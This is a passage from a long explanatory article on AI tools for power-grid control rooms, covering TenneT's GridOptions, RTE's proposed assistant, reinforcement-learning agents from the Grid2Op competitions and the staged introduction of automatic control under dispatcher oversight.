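RTE proposed combining hypervision, which organises the information, with an assistant that could exchange information with dispatchers. Older decision software either asked a fixed set of questions or carried out a fixed set of commands. RTE's assistant would request clarification when an instruction was ambiguous, and dispatchers could tell it things that were missing from the grid model. If a dispatcher rejected a switching action because a line was under maintenance until Thursday, the assistant would stop proposing that action until then.

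The paper also describes how the assistant should handle uncertainty. If the wind forecast were very unstable, the dispatcher could choose to follow the regional total, which is steadier, and the assistant would switch to local forecasts as they became more precise. It would show any uncertainty along with the probable cause, such as missing data or a poor forecast. During tense periods, it would interrupt less often and keep its messages short.

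Marot and colleagues also wanted the assistant to teach dispatchers, to protect their skills. After a switching action, it would report what then happened on the grid. Control rooms rarely follow up on decisions this way, so dispatchers get little feedback. The team recommended starting with routine, time-consuming jobs, where dispatchers could get used to the assistant at little risk.

All this is a proposal, which the paper supports with research on human decision-making and on assistants in other fields. The paper reports no test with dispatchers and calls for a first complete version to evaluate. TenneT started with something much narrower than the paper proposed.

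### How GridOptions finds its plans

GridOptions came out of TenneT's Control Room of the Future programme. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. This version considers only changes inside substations, not redispatch or the switching of individual lines. It produces a set of plans for the next day, each specifying how each substation should be configured at each time step.

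The tool starts from the same grid model and power forecasts that TenneT uses in its operations. It calculates the flows for every permitted configuration at every time step, with all elements in service and after each possible fault. It avoids the week-long search of TenneT's earlier study by using the simplified DC calculation and updating known flows instead of re-solving the whole grid each time.

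The three-node grid shows how such an update works. Opening line A–B displaces the 40 MW it carries. Adding that 40 MW to the 170 MW on A–C and subtracting it from the 130 MW on B–C gives 210 MW and 90 MW, the same result as a full DC solution. In a larger grid, the displaced power divides among many lines in fixed proportions, which a computer can calculate once and reuse for any forecast.

Before this calculation, the tool rejects any configuration that splits more than three substations at once, leaves either half of a split substation with fewer than two lines, or would let a single fault cut off part of the grid. The last rule would exclude opening line A–B in the three-node grid, because losing A–C would then isolate the plant at A.

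Many safe configurations remain, so a filter picks those that stay within limits for the longest part of the day. These stable configurations are the most practical to operate. The filter, which TenneT named after the game Tetris, selects the longest-lasting one first, then finds the time step with the fewest selected configurations and adds more there.

Next, the tool links configurations into plans for the whole day. It scores each plan on five objectives, all of which it tries to keep low:

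- the loading of lines with every element in service
- the loading of lines after a fault
- the number of times in the day at which anything changes
- the number of substations that are split
- the amount of switching needed to get from one configuration to the next

These objectives conflict. Suppose the day has three periods and the grid begins with all its substations unsplit. In that state, the busiest line is at 80% of its limit in the morning and 85% in the evening, but it would be overloaded at midday. With one substation split, the figures are 84%, 95% and 88%. One safe plan splits the substation only for midday, which gives a total loading of 80 + 95 + 85 = 260 and takes two switching actions. Another splits it in the morning and leaves it that way, for a total of 267 and one action. Let w be the penalty for each action:

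cost of splitting at midday only = 260 + 2w

cost of splitting all day = 267 + w

The midday plan is better if w is below 7, and the all-day plan is better if w is above 7. The correct w can't be calculated, because it depends on how much a dispatcher minds extra switching. GridOptions therefore draws many random sets of weights for its objectives and finds the best plans for each set. It treats the day as a network of possible states and searches for the best route through it, as a navigation program finds a route through a city.

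This produces too many plans for anyone to read. The tool groups them by the substations they use and keeps a few from each group: the best on each objective, the best on average and some with very few changes during the day. It usually forms four or five groups and keeps 20 to 30 plans in total. Only these go through the full AC calculation, in the same commercial program that TenneT uses for its other studies.

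No part of the first version of GridOptions learns from data, though TenneT's researchers describe it as AI-based. It combines very fast calculation with standard optimisation methods. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to make it faster.

### What the dispatcher sees and does

TenneT checks the next day's grid security the evening before, and dispatchers can wait about an hour for advice. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) breaks the work with GridOptions into 20 small steps as part of a study with the tool's eight users, all senior dispatchers.

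The dispatcher opens the tool, chooses the day and the version of the forecast, and looks first at the default plan, in which no substation is split. Dispatchers prefer this plan whenever it is feasible. A table shows the highest line loading at each time step, with values above the warning thresholds in yellow or red. If any values are red, the dispatcher opens a second table to see which lines would be overloaded, by how much, and after which fault.

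The dispatcher then adds the alternative plans to the first table and compares them. Each row shows the loading through the day, how many substations would change at each step and how many would be split. The dispatcher picks a promising plan, checks its detailed flows as before, and opens a drawing of each substation to see the exact switching actions. Some dispatchers skip the drawings because they already know the actions. The dispatcher gives the switching instructions, for example by telephone. GridOptions does not operate any switches.

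In one published example, changing two substations in the morning removed the overloads at every time step but one. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. A line loaded to 115% would then fall to between about 92% and 105%, so switching would sometimes be enough and sometimes redispatch would still be needed. They also found the new plans significantly better than those dispatchers usually considered, but left the detailed figures, which cover many congested days, for a separate article. The result is encouraging, though it comes from the tool's developers.

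In its first deployment, GridOptions tested a fixed shortlist of plans against the forecast for the next day, rather than looking for new plans every evening. The full search ran separately on historical days. TenneT would revise the list perhaps once a month, after going through the new plans with dispatchers. The list stayed fixed between revisions because the full search took too long and because dispatchers have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it, so a new set every day could overwhelm them.

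This compromise fits RTE's argument fairly well. Software explores thousands of configurations that nobody has time to try, and people examine the best ones before they have to rely on them. The drawback is that on an unusual day, dispatchers may need a plan that is not on the list.

### Several options instead of one answer

GridOptions follows an approach called evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against several options. This differs from what most people think of as decision support, in which the software recommends one action and the user accepts or rejects it. The computer scientist Tim Miller introduced the term "evaluative AI" in 2023.

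Supporters of this approach argue that dispatchers often have information the model lacks. For example, a crew may be working in a substation before the maintenance data shows it. If the software offers only one plan and that plan uses the substation, the dispatcher has to reject it and search for another by hand. GridOptions is designed to keep plans that use different substations, so the dispatcher can ignore every plan that involves this one and still have others. The 20 best-scoring plans would be much less useful here if they were all slight variations on the same idea.

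Comparing options also shows dispatchers what each plan gives up. A single recommendation has a balance between line loading and switching built into it, which the dispatcher may never learn. A table of options shows how much extra loading the simpler plan would involve. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to make dispatchers less likely to follow the software too readily or to ignore it when it is right. This is reasonable, but they base it on how the tool works, not on a comparison with dispatchers who received single recommendations.

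There are two good objections to giving dispatchers several options. First, reading them takes time and effort, as TenneT acknowledged when it settled on a shortlist. Second, all the options come from one grid model and one forecast, so an error in either can affect every option, and dispatchers will not find it by comparing them. The first version of GridOptions also does not show how uncertain the forecast is. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data is usually flawed and want to check plans afterwards against real-time data.

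### Different ways of working as real time approaches

In GridOptions, the dispatcher can choose the forecast, but otherwise can only choose which existing results to view. The dispatcher cannot keep the first half of a plan and ask for a better second half. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) works out how a later version could allow this.

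The researchers began with two sessions in TenneT's control room, in which dispatchers explained their thinking aloud as they worked. The decisions depended heavily on how much time was left and how far the dispatchers could trust the forecast. A day ahead, dispatchers have plenty of time, but the forecast may be wrong. As real time approaches, uncertainty falls and time pressure rises. The researchers concluded that no single way of working with software would suit the whole period, so they designed three different ways.

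| | Real time | Intraday | Day-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| Time pressure | High | Lower | Lowest |
| Dispatcher's part | Narrow the search, choose, act | Weigh trade-offs and refine plans | Compare forecasts, look for patterns |
| Software's part | Search fast | Search again after each choice | Search under several forecasts |
| Result | One plan | Plans that build on one another | Groups of plans for different forecasts |

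In real-time operation, the software alerts the dispatcher when a grid element fails and others exceed their limits. The dispatcher looks at the plans already prepared for that fault, then orders a quick check with the latest data because the grid must now be ready for the loss of another element. To get an answer in under five minutes, the dispatcher limits the search to one region. The software shows the results with their trade-offs, and the dispatcher adopts one plan.

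Intraday work allows more back and forth between the dispatcher and the software. The dispatcher notices, for example, that most of the good proposed plans configure one substation the same way. The dispatcher fixes that choice and asks the software to search for a second substation to go with it. If some congestion remains, the dispatcher fixes both and searches again, this time under two forecasts. The result is a staggered plan with later steps that the dispatcher can take if conditions get worse. The software then repeats the calculation with each new forecast and alerts the dispatcher if the plan stops working.

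Removing some overloads requires action at a combination of substations. A dispatcher who built a plan from scratch, one substation at a time, could easily miss such a combination. In this pattern, the dispatcher's first choice comes from plans that already involve several substations, which lowers that risk but does not remove it.

A day ahead, the dispatcher might see four forecasts that all predict congestion, in different places and of different severity. It is too early to commit to a plan. The dispatcher picks two forecasts that differ in an important way and has the software find plans for each, then test each set of plans against the other forecast. If a plan works reasonably well under both, the dispatcher can add further steps to it, but may still decide to wait and see how the forecasts change.

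Koster and colleagues also sketched an interface with a timeline that runs from the present to 48 hours ahead. It shows expected congestion at the top, the dispatcher's chosen plans in the middle and a record of the searches at the bottom. As time passes, a problem moves along the timeline from the day-ahead pattern towards real time, and the work already done on it stays visible.

The control-room sessions informed this design, but the paper reports no test in which dispatchers used it to manage congestion, and so cannot show whether the patterns would lead to better decisions. The five-minute search would also have to be much faster than the first version of GridOptions, which could take about an hour. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that TenneT's new in-house analysis platform made standard security calculations at least ten times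 as fast. A tenfold gain would cut an hour to six minutes, but the reported figure is not for GridOptions' search.

The real-time pattern also qualifies the argument for evaluative AI. When a decision is needed within minutes, the researchers want the dispatcher and the software to settle on one plan quickly, having explored a wider range of options earlier in the day. Dispatchers can still make the decisions in this design largely because they do most of their thinking before the emergency.

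### AI4REALNET's congestion assistant

RTE and TenneT are partners in AI4REALNET, a project that runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million and also covers railways and air traffic. Its industry partners defined a congestion assistant with a broader scope than GridOptions. According to *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), the assistant would monitor the whole transmission grid using live SCADA data and other control-room tools.

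When the assistant predicts a problem, it first sends the dispatcher an alert with a confidence level. It has to hold back minor alerts, since too many would distract the dispatcher from the important ones. It then proposes actions, which can include changing the grid's topology, redispatching generation and curtailing renewable plants. The dispatcher chooses, and the assistant is supposed to learn from the response.

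Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, add a useful way to think about timing. Every action has a last time to decide:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Suppose an overload is forecast for 18:00, redispatch takes three hours and switching takes ten minutes. The dispatcher has to decide on redispatch by 15:00 but can leave switching until 17:50. Relying on switching allows time for a better forecast, but if the dispatcher discovers at 17:00 that switching will not be enough, it is too late to redispatch. An alert with a confidence level is therefore most useful before 15:00, while the dispatcher can still choose between the two.

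The confidence level also has to match how often the alerts are right. If alerts marked 80% are right only half the time, dispatchers will either take unnecessary action or learn to ignore them. The project's second use case deals with part of this problem, the move from a simulator to a real grid, where measurements contain errors and gaps. When the assistant lacks the data it needs, the dispatcher would supply it.

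### From the research project to AINETUS

AI4REALNET's partners are turning parts of this work into AINETUS, an open-source project hosted by LF Energy, an organisation for shared energy software. *AINETUS*, a presentation by AI4REALNET's coordinator, Bessa, lists the project's main parts. Some are agents that use reinforcement learning to choose grid actions. They learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which actions earn a high score over time. Other parts estimate uncertainty, predict when an agent is about to fail, or calculate power flows quickly with a neural network. An interface called InteractiveAI shows the grid, the alerts and the suggested actions, which the dispatcher can adopt.

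A dispatcher who has to check every suggestion equally carefully saves little time. A reliable warning that an AI agent is likely to fail would let the dispatcher concentrate on the doubtful cases. However, the warning would have to work in situations unlike those in the training data, where failures are hardest to predict.

For now, AINETUS is a set of components for development and testing. LF Energy's *AINETUS* page lists the project at the "sandbox" stage, with a current focus on real-time topological actions and redispatch. Future uses include voltage control and better alarm management. The agents train in Grid2Op, the open-source grid simulator begun at RTE, where TSOs can test them before any operational use. Bessa said the parts had already been tested within the research project, and that the partners planned to combine them on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. More releases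 were due in September 2026 and March 2027. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that the move to LF Energy should keep the software available and maintained after the EU project ends.

### What dispatchers use now

The plans for AI in control rooms are far ahead of what dispatchers have on their screens:

| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| GridOptions for nine substations, with a fixed shortlist | In the daily process at one TenneT control room |
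| ReFlow | In use at TenneT for security calculations |
| AINETUS agents, alerts and interface | Testing in simulators and research settings |
| GridOptions with two-way planning | Design and interface prototype |
| One hypervision environment for the whole control room | Long-term plan |

GridOptions is one of many tools that dispatchers use. Koster found in 2025 that dispatchers consulted it to compare its plans with their own judgement, and described it as at an early stage of development. Dispatchers still had to combine its output with weather forecasts, market prices, maintenance schedules and phone calls. Hypervision was meant to end that work, but Koster describes it as a vision far beyond what is feasible in daily operations.

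Other TSOs are also moving toward decision support software, at different speeds. NESO, Great Britain's system operator, found that 13 TSOs in Europe, Asia and the United States had partly developed and operational software for choosing grid configurations, but judged the technology to be at an early stage. Staff at both TSOs in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) still look for switching plans by hand, relying on experience. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* (2026), from a project with all four German TSOs, reports that this manual approach is common and limits the range and quality of switching measures.

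The search for grid topology plans is improving quickly. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) uses TenneT data and presents a method that finds every best trade-off between objectives for a full day within a simplified grid model. Dispatchers would still need time to understand the plans it finds.

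## The case for automatic control by trained agents

Even if GridOptions becomes faster, a dispatcher must still read its plans, compare them and order the switching before they take effect. Automatic control would remove these steps. The main candidates for it are agents trained by reinforcement learning, which have won competitions on simulated grids since 2019, but most automatic controllers on real transmission grids use other methods.

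### Why let a machine act

Running a power grid requires many decisions. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers from MIT, RTE and other institutions, divides a test grid of 118 substations into 11 zones and requires a decision in each zone every five minutes, or about 3,200 a day. Most are decisions to do nothing, but a person or an automated system still has to check whether action is needed.

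The decisions also affect one another. Switching that frees capacity in one zone can overload a line far away, and a substation must wait after switching before it can switch again. Marchesini and colleagues consider such switching practically unworkable for people. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, a collection of AI uses from the UN's telecommunications agency, adds that manual adjustments vary with the dispatcher's expertise and cover few scenarios.

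Speed can also save money, because a TSO that trusts a curative action to work after a fault can skip preventive redispatch. Suppose prevention costs €600 an hour, and the fault it guards against occurs once in 1,000 hours and lasts five hours. Prevention costs €600,000 over that period, while the same remedy used only after the fault costs €3,000. But if a failed response would cause €10 million of damage, waiting for the fault is cheaper only if the controller fails less than about 6% of the time.

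### What a trained agent learns

Reinforcement learning treats grid operation as a long series of choices. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, describe its four parts:

- **State:** what the agent observes, such as the loading of each line, the output of each plant, demand, and the current connections. On the 118-substation grid, this can mean more than 4,000 numbers.
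- **Actions:** switching a line, regrouping connections in a substation, changing a plant's output, or charging or discharging a battery.
- **Transitions:** how the current state and the chosen action lead to the next state. Physics determines part of this, and chance determines the rest through weather, demand and faults.
- **Reward:** a number the agent receives after each step, which is higher when the step went well.

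The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In most recent work, the policy is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to make the expected discounted reward as large as possible:

E_π [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E_π [ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here s is the state, a the action and r the reward at step t. E_π is the average over everything that might happen if the agent follows π. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

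In the three-node grid, clearing the overload on B–C lowers the immediate reward, which is why later rewards matter. For redispatch, Marchesini and colleagues use a reward of 1 minus the average loading of the connected lines. If line A–B has a limit of 220 MW, the three lines are at 77%, 108% and 18% of their limits during the overload, and the reward is 0.32. After the 30 MW redispatch, they are at 82%, 100% and 27%, and the reward falls to 0.30.

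Suppose an overload would black out the grid after six steps if left alone, ending the rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, ignoring the overload earns about 1.5 in total, while redispatch keeps the grid running and earns 3.0. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 0.63 and 0.60, so a designer who chose γ this badly would train the agent to ignore the overload.

Simple rewards can work better than elaborate ones. Zetto and colleagues compared six rewards on the 14-substation test grid. Their agent kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of a four-week period when the reward was based only on whether the grid survived, and about 56% when the reward combined several goals.

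### One step in Grid2Op

Grid2Op, the simulator in which most of these agents train, moves forward in five-minute steps. Suppose a line reaches 104% of its limit at 14:00. A typical agent then goes through the following sequence:

1. The agent compares the highest line loading with a threshold, often 97% or 98%. Below the threshold it would do nothing, but at 104% it looks for a remedy.
2. The policy network ranks the available actions. The agent tests the best ones in a limited simulation based on forecasts, and finds that moving one line to the other busbar would bring the highest loading down to 93%.
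3. The agent submits that action. By default, Grid2Op accepts changes at only one substation and one line per step.
4. Grid2Op triggers any random events, such as a storm that disconnects a line, and then applies the action. A fault can therefore happen after the agent has chosen but before its action takes effect.
5. Grid2Op updates waiting times and maintenance, runs a full AC power flow, and gives the agent a reward and the new state for 14:05.

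If an action does not work, the agent has little time to try another. Grid2Op disconnects a line that stays above its limit for more than three steps, and disconnects it at once if the loading exceeds 200%. The run ends if a plant or a customer loses its connection to the grid.

Grid2Op handles voltage and the balance of supply and demand by itself. Its basic form also does not enforce the N-1 rule, so an agent can do well while running a grid that a single fault would bring down. To make agents prepare for faults, designers can add an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning.

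*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, by researchers at Radboud University and TenneT, measures how much preparing for faults helps and how long it takes. The team wrote two programs that follow fixed rules. One, the greedy search, simulates every switching action and picks the one that leaves the busiest line least loaded. The other, the N-1 search, also simulates the loss of selected lines after each action. The team then trained a neural network to copy both programs' decisions through imitation learning, in which a network learns from examples instead of rewards.

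| Method, on 14 substations | Days completed with random line outages | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 46.6% | – |
| Greedy search | 81.8% | 0.7 seconds |
| N-1 search | 92.4% | 4.7 seconds |
| Network alone | 86.3% | 0.0006 seconds |
| Network with simulation and N-1 search | 95.2% | 0.09 seconds |

The network alone was about 8,000 times as fast as the N-1 search but completed fewer days. The combination did best and was still about 50 times as fast as the search. On a small grid, learning can therefore make a careful search much faster without making it less reliable. A network without the search's checks is a weaker candidate for automatic control.

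### The competitions from 2019 to 2023

RTE ran a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network every year from 2019 to 2023 to interest AI researchers in the problem. The first edition lasted six weeks and used an earlier simulator. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) explains that that edition's score rewarded spare capacity on the lines. Later editions used Grid2Op and gradually added larger grids, more kinds of action and simulated attacks by an opponent.

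| Edition | Substations | Permitted actions | Added difficulty | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Switching | None | Reinforcement learning, in one case starting from imitation |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Switching | Year-long runs, planned maintenance | Reinforcement learning with a network shaped like the grid |
| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 | Switching, redispatch, curtailment | Attacks on the smaller grid, a changing energy mix on the larger | Learned ranking of actions, then simulation |
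| 2021 | 36 | As before | Attacks, alarms to a dispatcher | Fixed rules, a learned network and redispatch |
| 2022 | 118 | As before, plus batteries | Attacks, 40% renewables | Learned policy with a redispatch optimiser |
| 2023, Île-de-France | 118 in three zones | As before, in all zones at once | Attacks, alerts, carbon emissions | Learned policy with a redispatch optimiser |

Some of the early winners' ideas became standard. A 2019 winner introduced the loading threshold below which the agent does nothing, and the spring 2020 winner added a rule to reconnect lines whenever possible. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won in summer 2020 without any expertise in power systems, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021). Its agent also returned the grid to its original connections when conditions were safe.

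Methods without any learning also did well. In the summer 2020 contest on the larger grid, the second-placed program simulated a fixed list of 200 actions. In 2022, the runner-up combined a brute-force search over 314 switching actions with a redispatch optimiser. That team also tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on its search. The third-placed program tried 1,000 randomly chosen line-switching actions combined with redispatch.

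Scoring changed along with the tasks. By 2021, alarms counted for 30% of the score, so an agent that was about to fail could gain points by warning a person in time. The Île-de-France edition in 2023 combined three scores, one for the cost of operation and blackouts, one for avoiding curtailment and one for alerts. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper from a French software company that competed, gives the results:

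| Participant | Total | Operation | Renewables | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second team | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third team | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

Weights of 60% for operation, 15% for renewables and 25% for alerts reproduce all three totals. The second team ran the grid slightly better and curtailed much less renewable power, so Artelys owed its lead to its alerts. Artelys reports that it finished first on the private leaderboard, but van der Sar and colleagues put the French company La Javaness first and Artelys second. Both companies used similar methods, so the disagreement matters little for judging the technology.

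Delft University of Technology also reran the 2022 task in 2023. Its *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023) reports 12 teams and 410 submissions. A team with members from the University of California, Santa Cruz won with 58.98 points out of 100, ahead of teams with 54.44 and 42.44. Scores from different editions are not comparable because the grids and scoring rules changed.

### How the 2022 winner works

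The Viennese company enliteAI won the 2022 competition with an agent based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* describes the design. The competition grid allowed 72,958 different switching actions at each step. The team first ran a brute-force search to find the 2,000 that helped most often, and discarded the rest.

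During training, the agent searches a tree of possible futures. Starting from an overloaded grid, it tries an action, runs the simulation forward to the next moment when a line is close to its limit, and tries another. It chooses each action based on how well that action has turned out so far, how highly the policy network rates it, and how rarely the search has tried it. The network then learns to imitate the search's choices, which gives the next search better suggestions.

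enliteAI made two changes that reduced the computing power needed. AlphaZero normally trains a network to estimate how good a position is, but enliteAI used a formula that assumes the current reward will continue for a while. This assumption is usually reasonable because grid conditions rarely change much within a few steps. The search also stops once it has found enough ways back to a safe state. With these changes, training needed 64 processor cores and one graphics chip.

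Switching cannot clear every overload, so the team added a redispatch optimiser. It generates many possible changes to plant output, simulates them, keeps the best, and generates new ones close to those. The agent uses switching alone if that clears the overload, and otherwise redispatch alone if that does. If neither is enough, it takes the network's five best switching actions, calculates a separate redispatch for each, and picks the combination that leaves the least congestion.

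The team tested several versions on 52 simulated weeks with random line failures, and ran each week ten times:

| Version | Steps survived | Average redispatch and curtailment |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 19.2% | 0 MW |
| Brute-force search over 2,000 switching actions | 61.1% | 0 MW |
| Network's first choice | 50.4% | 0 MW |
| Best of the network's top 25 after simulation | 65.3% | 0 MW |
| Redispatch optimiser alone | 74.5% | 988 MW |
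| Network and redispatch optimiser | 82.1% | 396 MW |

The combined agent kept the grid running longer than the optimiser alone and used 60% less redispatch and curtailment. It took about a twentieth of a second per step. Without any simulation, the learned network did worse than the brute-force search, so its value is in suggesting what to simulate.

Surviving 82% of steps was a very good result in a competition designed to break agents, but it is far below what a TSO would need. The frequency of attacks was artificial, so the figure does not measure the failure rate on a real grid. It does show that the best agent of 2022 regularly met situations it could not handle.

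### Why its makers left the choice to dispatchers

A year later, the same team rebuilt the agent as a decision support tool, described in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023). The tool monitors the grid, searches for remedies when a line is about to overload, and shows the dispatcher a ranked list. Before confirming an option, the dispatcher can test each one in a simulator, including how it would hold up if further grid elements were lost.

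Their main reason was to preserve human control and accountability. They also wanted TSOs to be able to adopt the agent without replacing their existing procedures. They found little need to save time by skipping the dispatcher's approval, because most congestion is foreseeable and even unexpected problems usually leave a few minutes to respond. The agent produces its list in under three seconds, which leaves nearly all of that time for the dispatcher.

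A test with incorrect wind forecasts gave another reason for caution. The team planned switching for one forecast and then changed the wind, for example by raising output 25% in the east and lowering it 25% in the west. More than three quarters of the planned actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse, in some cases causing potentially disastrous overloads. These plans used switching alone and the agent could not revise them, so an agent acting live would probably do better. Still, an automatic system would need a way to recognise actions that could backfire if the forecast is wrong before carrying them out.

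The advisory version also lets dispatchers set how much they prefer switching to redispatch. On about 245 simulated days with congestion, the results were as follows:

| Preference for switching | Congestion left, compared with no action | Switching, compared with switching only | Redispatch, compared with redispatch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (redispatch only) | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
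| 0.5 | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| 1 (switching only) | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

At a setting of 0.5, the agent needed only a fifth of the redispatch and left less congestion. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 eliminated most of the remaining redispatch but required 50% more switching. An automatic agent could use any of these settings, but someone would have to choose one in advance for all situations, while a dispatcher can choose a different one on a day when crews are working in the substations.

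The competitions' organisers had reached a similar view. Marot (2022), presenting the earlier results for RTE, judged that agents were still far from near-perfect, TSOs would not let them run autonomously, and dispatchers would not trust them. RTE therefore aimed for an assistant that communicates with dispatchers and gives them control.

### What has happened since 2025

Recent research has nearly solved the smallest competition grid but has made less progress on large ones. On the 14-substation grid from 2019, the agent by Zetto and colleagues survived 98.43% of steps, compared with 92.83% for enliteAI's method in their tests and 91.80% for the best agent without a tree search. The tree search requires much more training, about 40 million steps compared with 100,000 for the agent without one.

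The least restricted action list worked best. Removing only mirror-image actions led to faster and steadier learning than keeping only the 82 actions that passed an N-1 filter. Zetto and colleagues suggest that too short a list can leave the agent with no action that relieves extreme congestion. This is a problem for larger grids, where teams have had to discard most actions to make training possible.

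Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning methods without a tree search or a drastically shortened list of actions. They gave several agents control of different parts of the grid, much as TSOs divide control between zones. On 14 substations, the best group of agents kept the grid running 79% of the time over two years of test data, compared with 38% for a single agent and 18% for doing nothing. On 118 substations, the same method failed at switching.

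The researchers identify several reasons the agents struggle. One substation on the larger grid has more than 65,000 possible configurations, so agents rarely find a good sequence of actions by chance. An action that helps one zone may overload another, and an agent that sees only its own zone has trouble connecting a later failure with its earlier choice. Early mistakes are also hard to undo. Requiring agents in training to avoid cutting off customers or splitting the grid did not produce a safe and useful agent, and the best result on the small grid fell to 19%.

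Redispatch was easier than switching. The number of quantities to adjust grows steadily with the number of plants and batteries, whereas the number of switching configurations multiplies. On the 118-substation grid, the best agent kept the grid running 67% of the time, compared with 29% for doing nothing and 34% for a simple rule that reconnects lines.

New competitions may provide better evidence about trained agents. AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* page announced a Grid2Op contest for 2026. RTE and several partners started another series in September 2026, using three years of data on the connections of the French transmission grid. According to LF Energy (2026), the first task is to create realistic generation and demand figures, which the public dataset lacks. A possible later task is AI for managing the grid's topology.

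### Automatic controllers on real grids

Transmission grids already depend on machines that act without human approval. Protection relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. TSOs also use special protection schemes, which respond to a particular event, for example by disconnecting a power plant when a certain line trips. Engineers study the event and write the rule beforehand.

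RTE's adaptive zone controllers are more flexible. Each one monitors the lines in a small part of the grid and calculates which measures, such as switching, curtailment and battery charging, would keep them within limits. These local systems are separate from the software in the control centre.

The three-node grid with wind farms at A and B shows how a fixed rule, an optimiser and a learned agent differ. Suppose the farm at A produces 70 MW and the farm at B produces 90 MW when line A–C fails. All 160 MW now has to reach C through line B–C, which has a limit of 120 MW.

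- **A fixed rule** might disconnect the whole farm at A. The flow on B–C falls to 90 MW, at the cost of 70 MW of wind power.
- **An optimiser** calculates that curtailing 40 MW is enough. It works out a new answer each time from a model of the grid and a list of limits.
- **A learned agent** picks an action that led to high rewards in similar simulated situations. It may also curtail 40 MW, but nothing in the method guarantees this.

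In every case the gas plant at C makes up the lost power. Engineers can work through a fixed rule in advance and inspect an optimiser's limits and goals, though both will fail if the grid model is wrong. With a learned agent, they mostly have to test many situations and hope the untested ones are similar. The long record of protection schemes is therefore good evidence that automatic control can work on a transmission grid, but weak evidence that learned agents are ready for it.

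China's grid companies have taken a strong interest in learned agents. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) came from a research institute in California that belongs to State Grid, China's largest grid company. The researchers trained an agent called Grid Mind to control voltage and tested it in tens of thousands of simulated scenarios on a 14-node grid.

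More recent Chinese projects on working grids concern local distribution. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a pilot in Xinchang County that uses reinforcement learning. In the nearby city of Jiaxing, State Grid's local company uses Qihang, a decision support tool that it describes as a virtual chief dispatcher. China Daily (2025) reports that Qihang helped the dispatcher on duty deal with a tripping fault a few hours after a typhoon made landfall in July 2025. Neither project is evidence that a learned agent can run a transmission grid by itself.

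### What to hand over first

Marchesini and colleagues expect learned agents to enter existing control-room procedures in stages. TSOs would first test an agent in simulation. They would then run it in shadow mode, where it makes decisions using live data. Staff would compare these decisions with the dispatchers' but not carry them out. Safety filters would also block actions that break set limits. Wider use would come only after that.

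Curtailment and battery charging within one zone are the most sensible starting point for automatic control. Agents learn these adjustments more easily than switching, a person can reverse most of them quickly, and an optimiser can take over if the agent fails. Starting there also fits the supervised arrangement that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe.

Automatic switching would come later and would probably begin with the switches that connect two busbars. According to TenneT's presentation at the Delft event, these switches can be operated remotely, and TenneT's planning tool should ideally use only them. Other changes may require coordination with people in the substation, which an agent trained in Grid2Op has never had to account for.

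Dispatchers would keep the decisions that are hard to express as a reward. They would decide whether to accept a temporary breach of the N-1 rule, which customers to disconnect in an emergency, and whether one zone should take on more risk to relieve another. They would also set the limits within which the agents act and decide when to switch an agent off.

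## The case for language models that run the dispatcher's studies

GridOptions and the agents trained in Grid2Op search for remedies. Other researchers think dispatchers mainly lack the time to set up studies in separate programs and read the results. They want to give that work to a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), which can turn a plain-language question into commands for other software. Established power-flow solvers would still do the calculations, and dispatchers would make the decisions.

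### Why time is short

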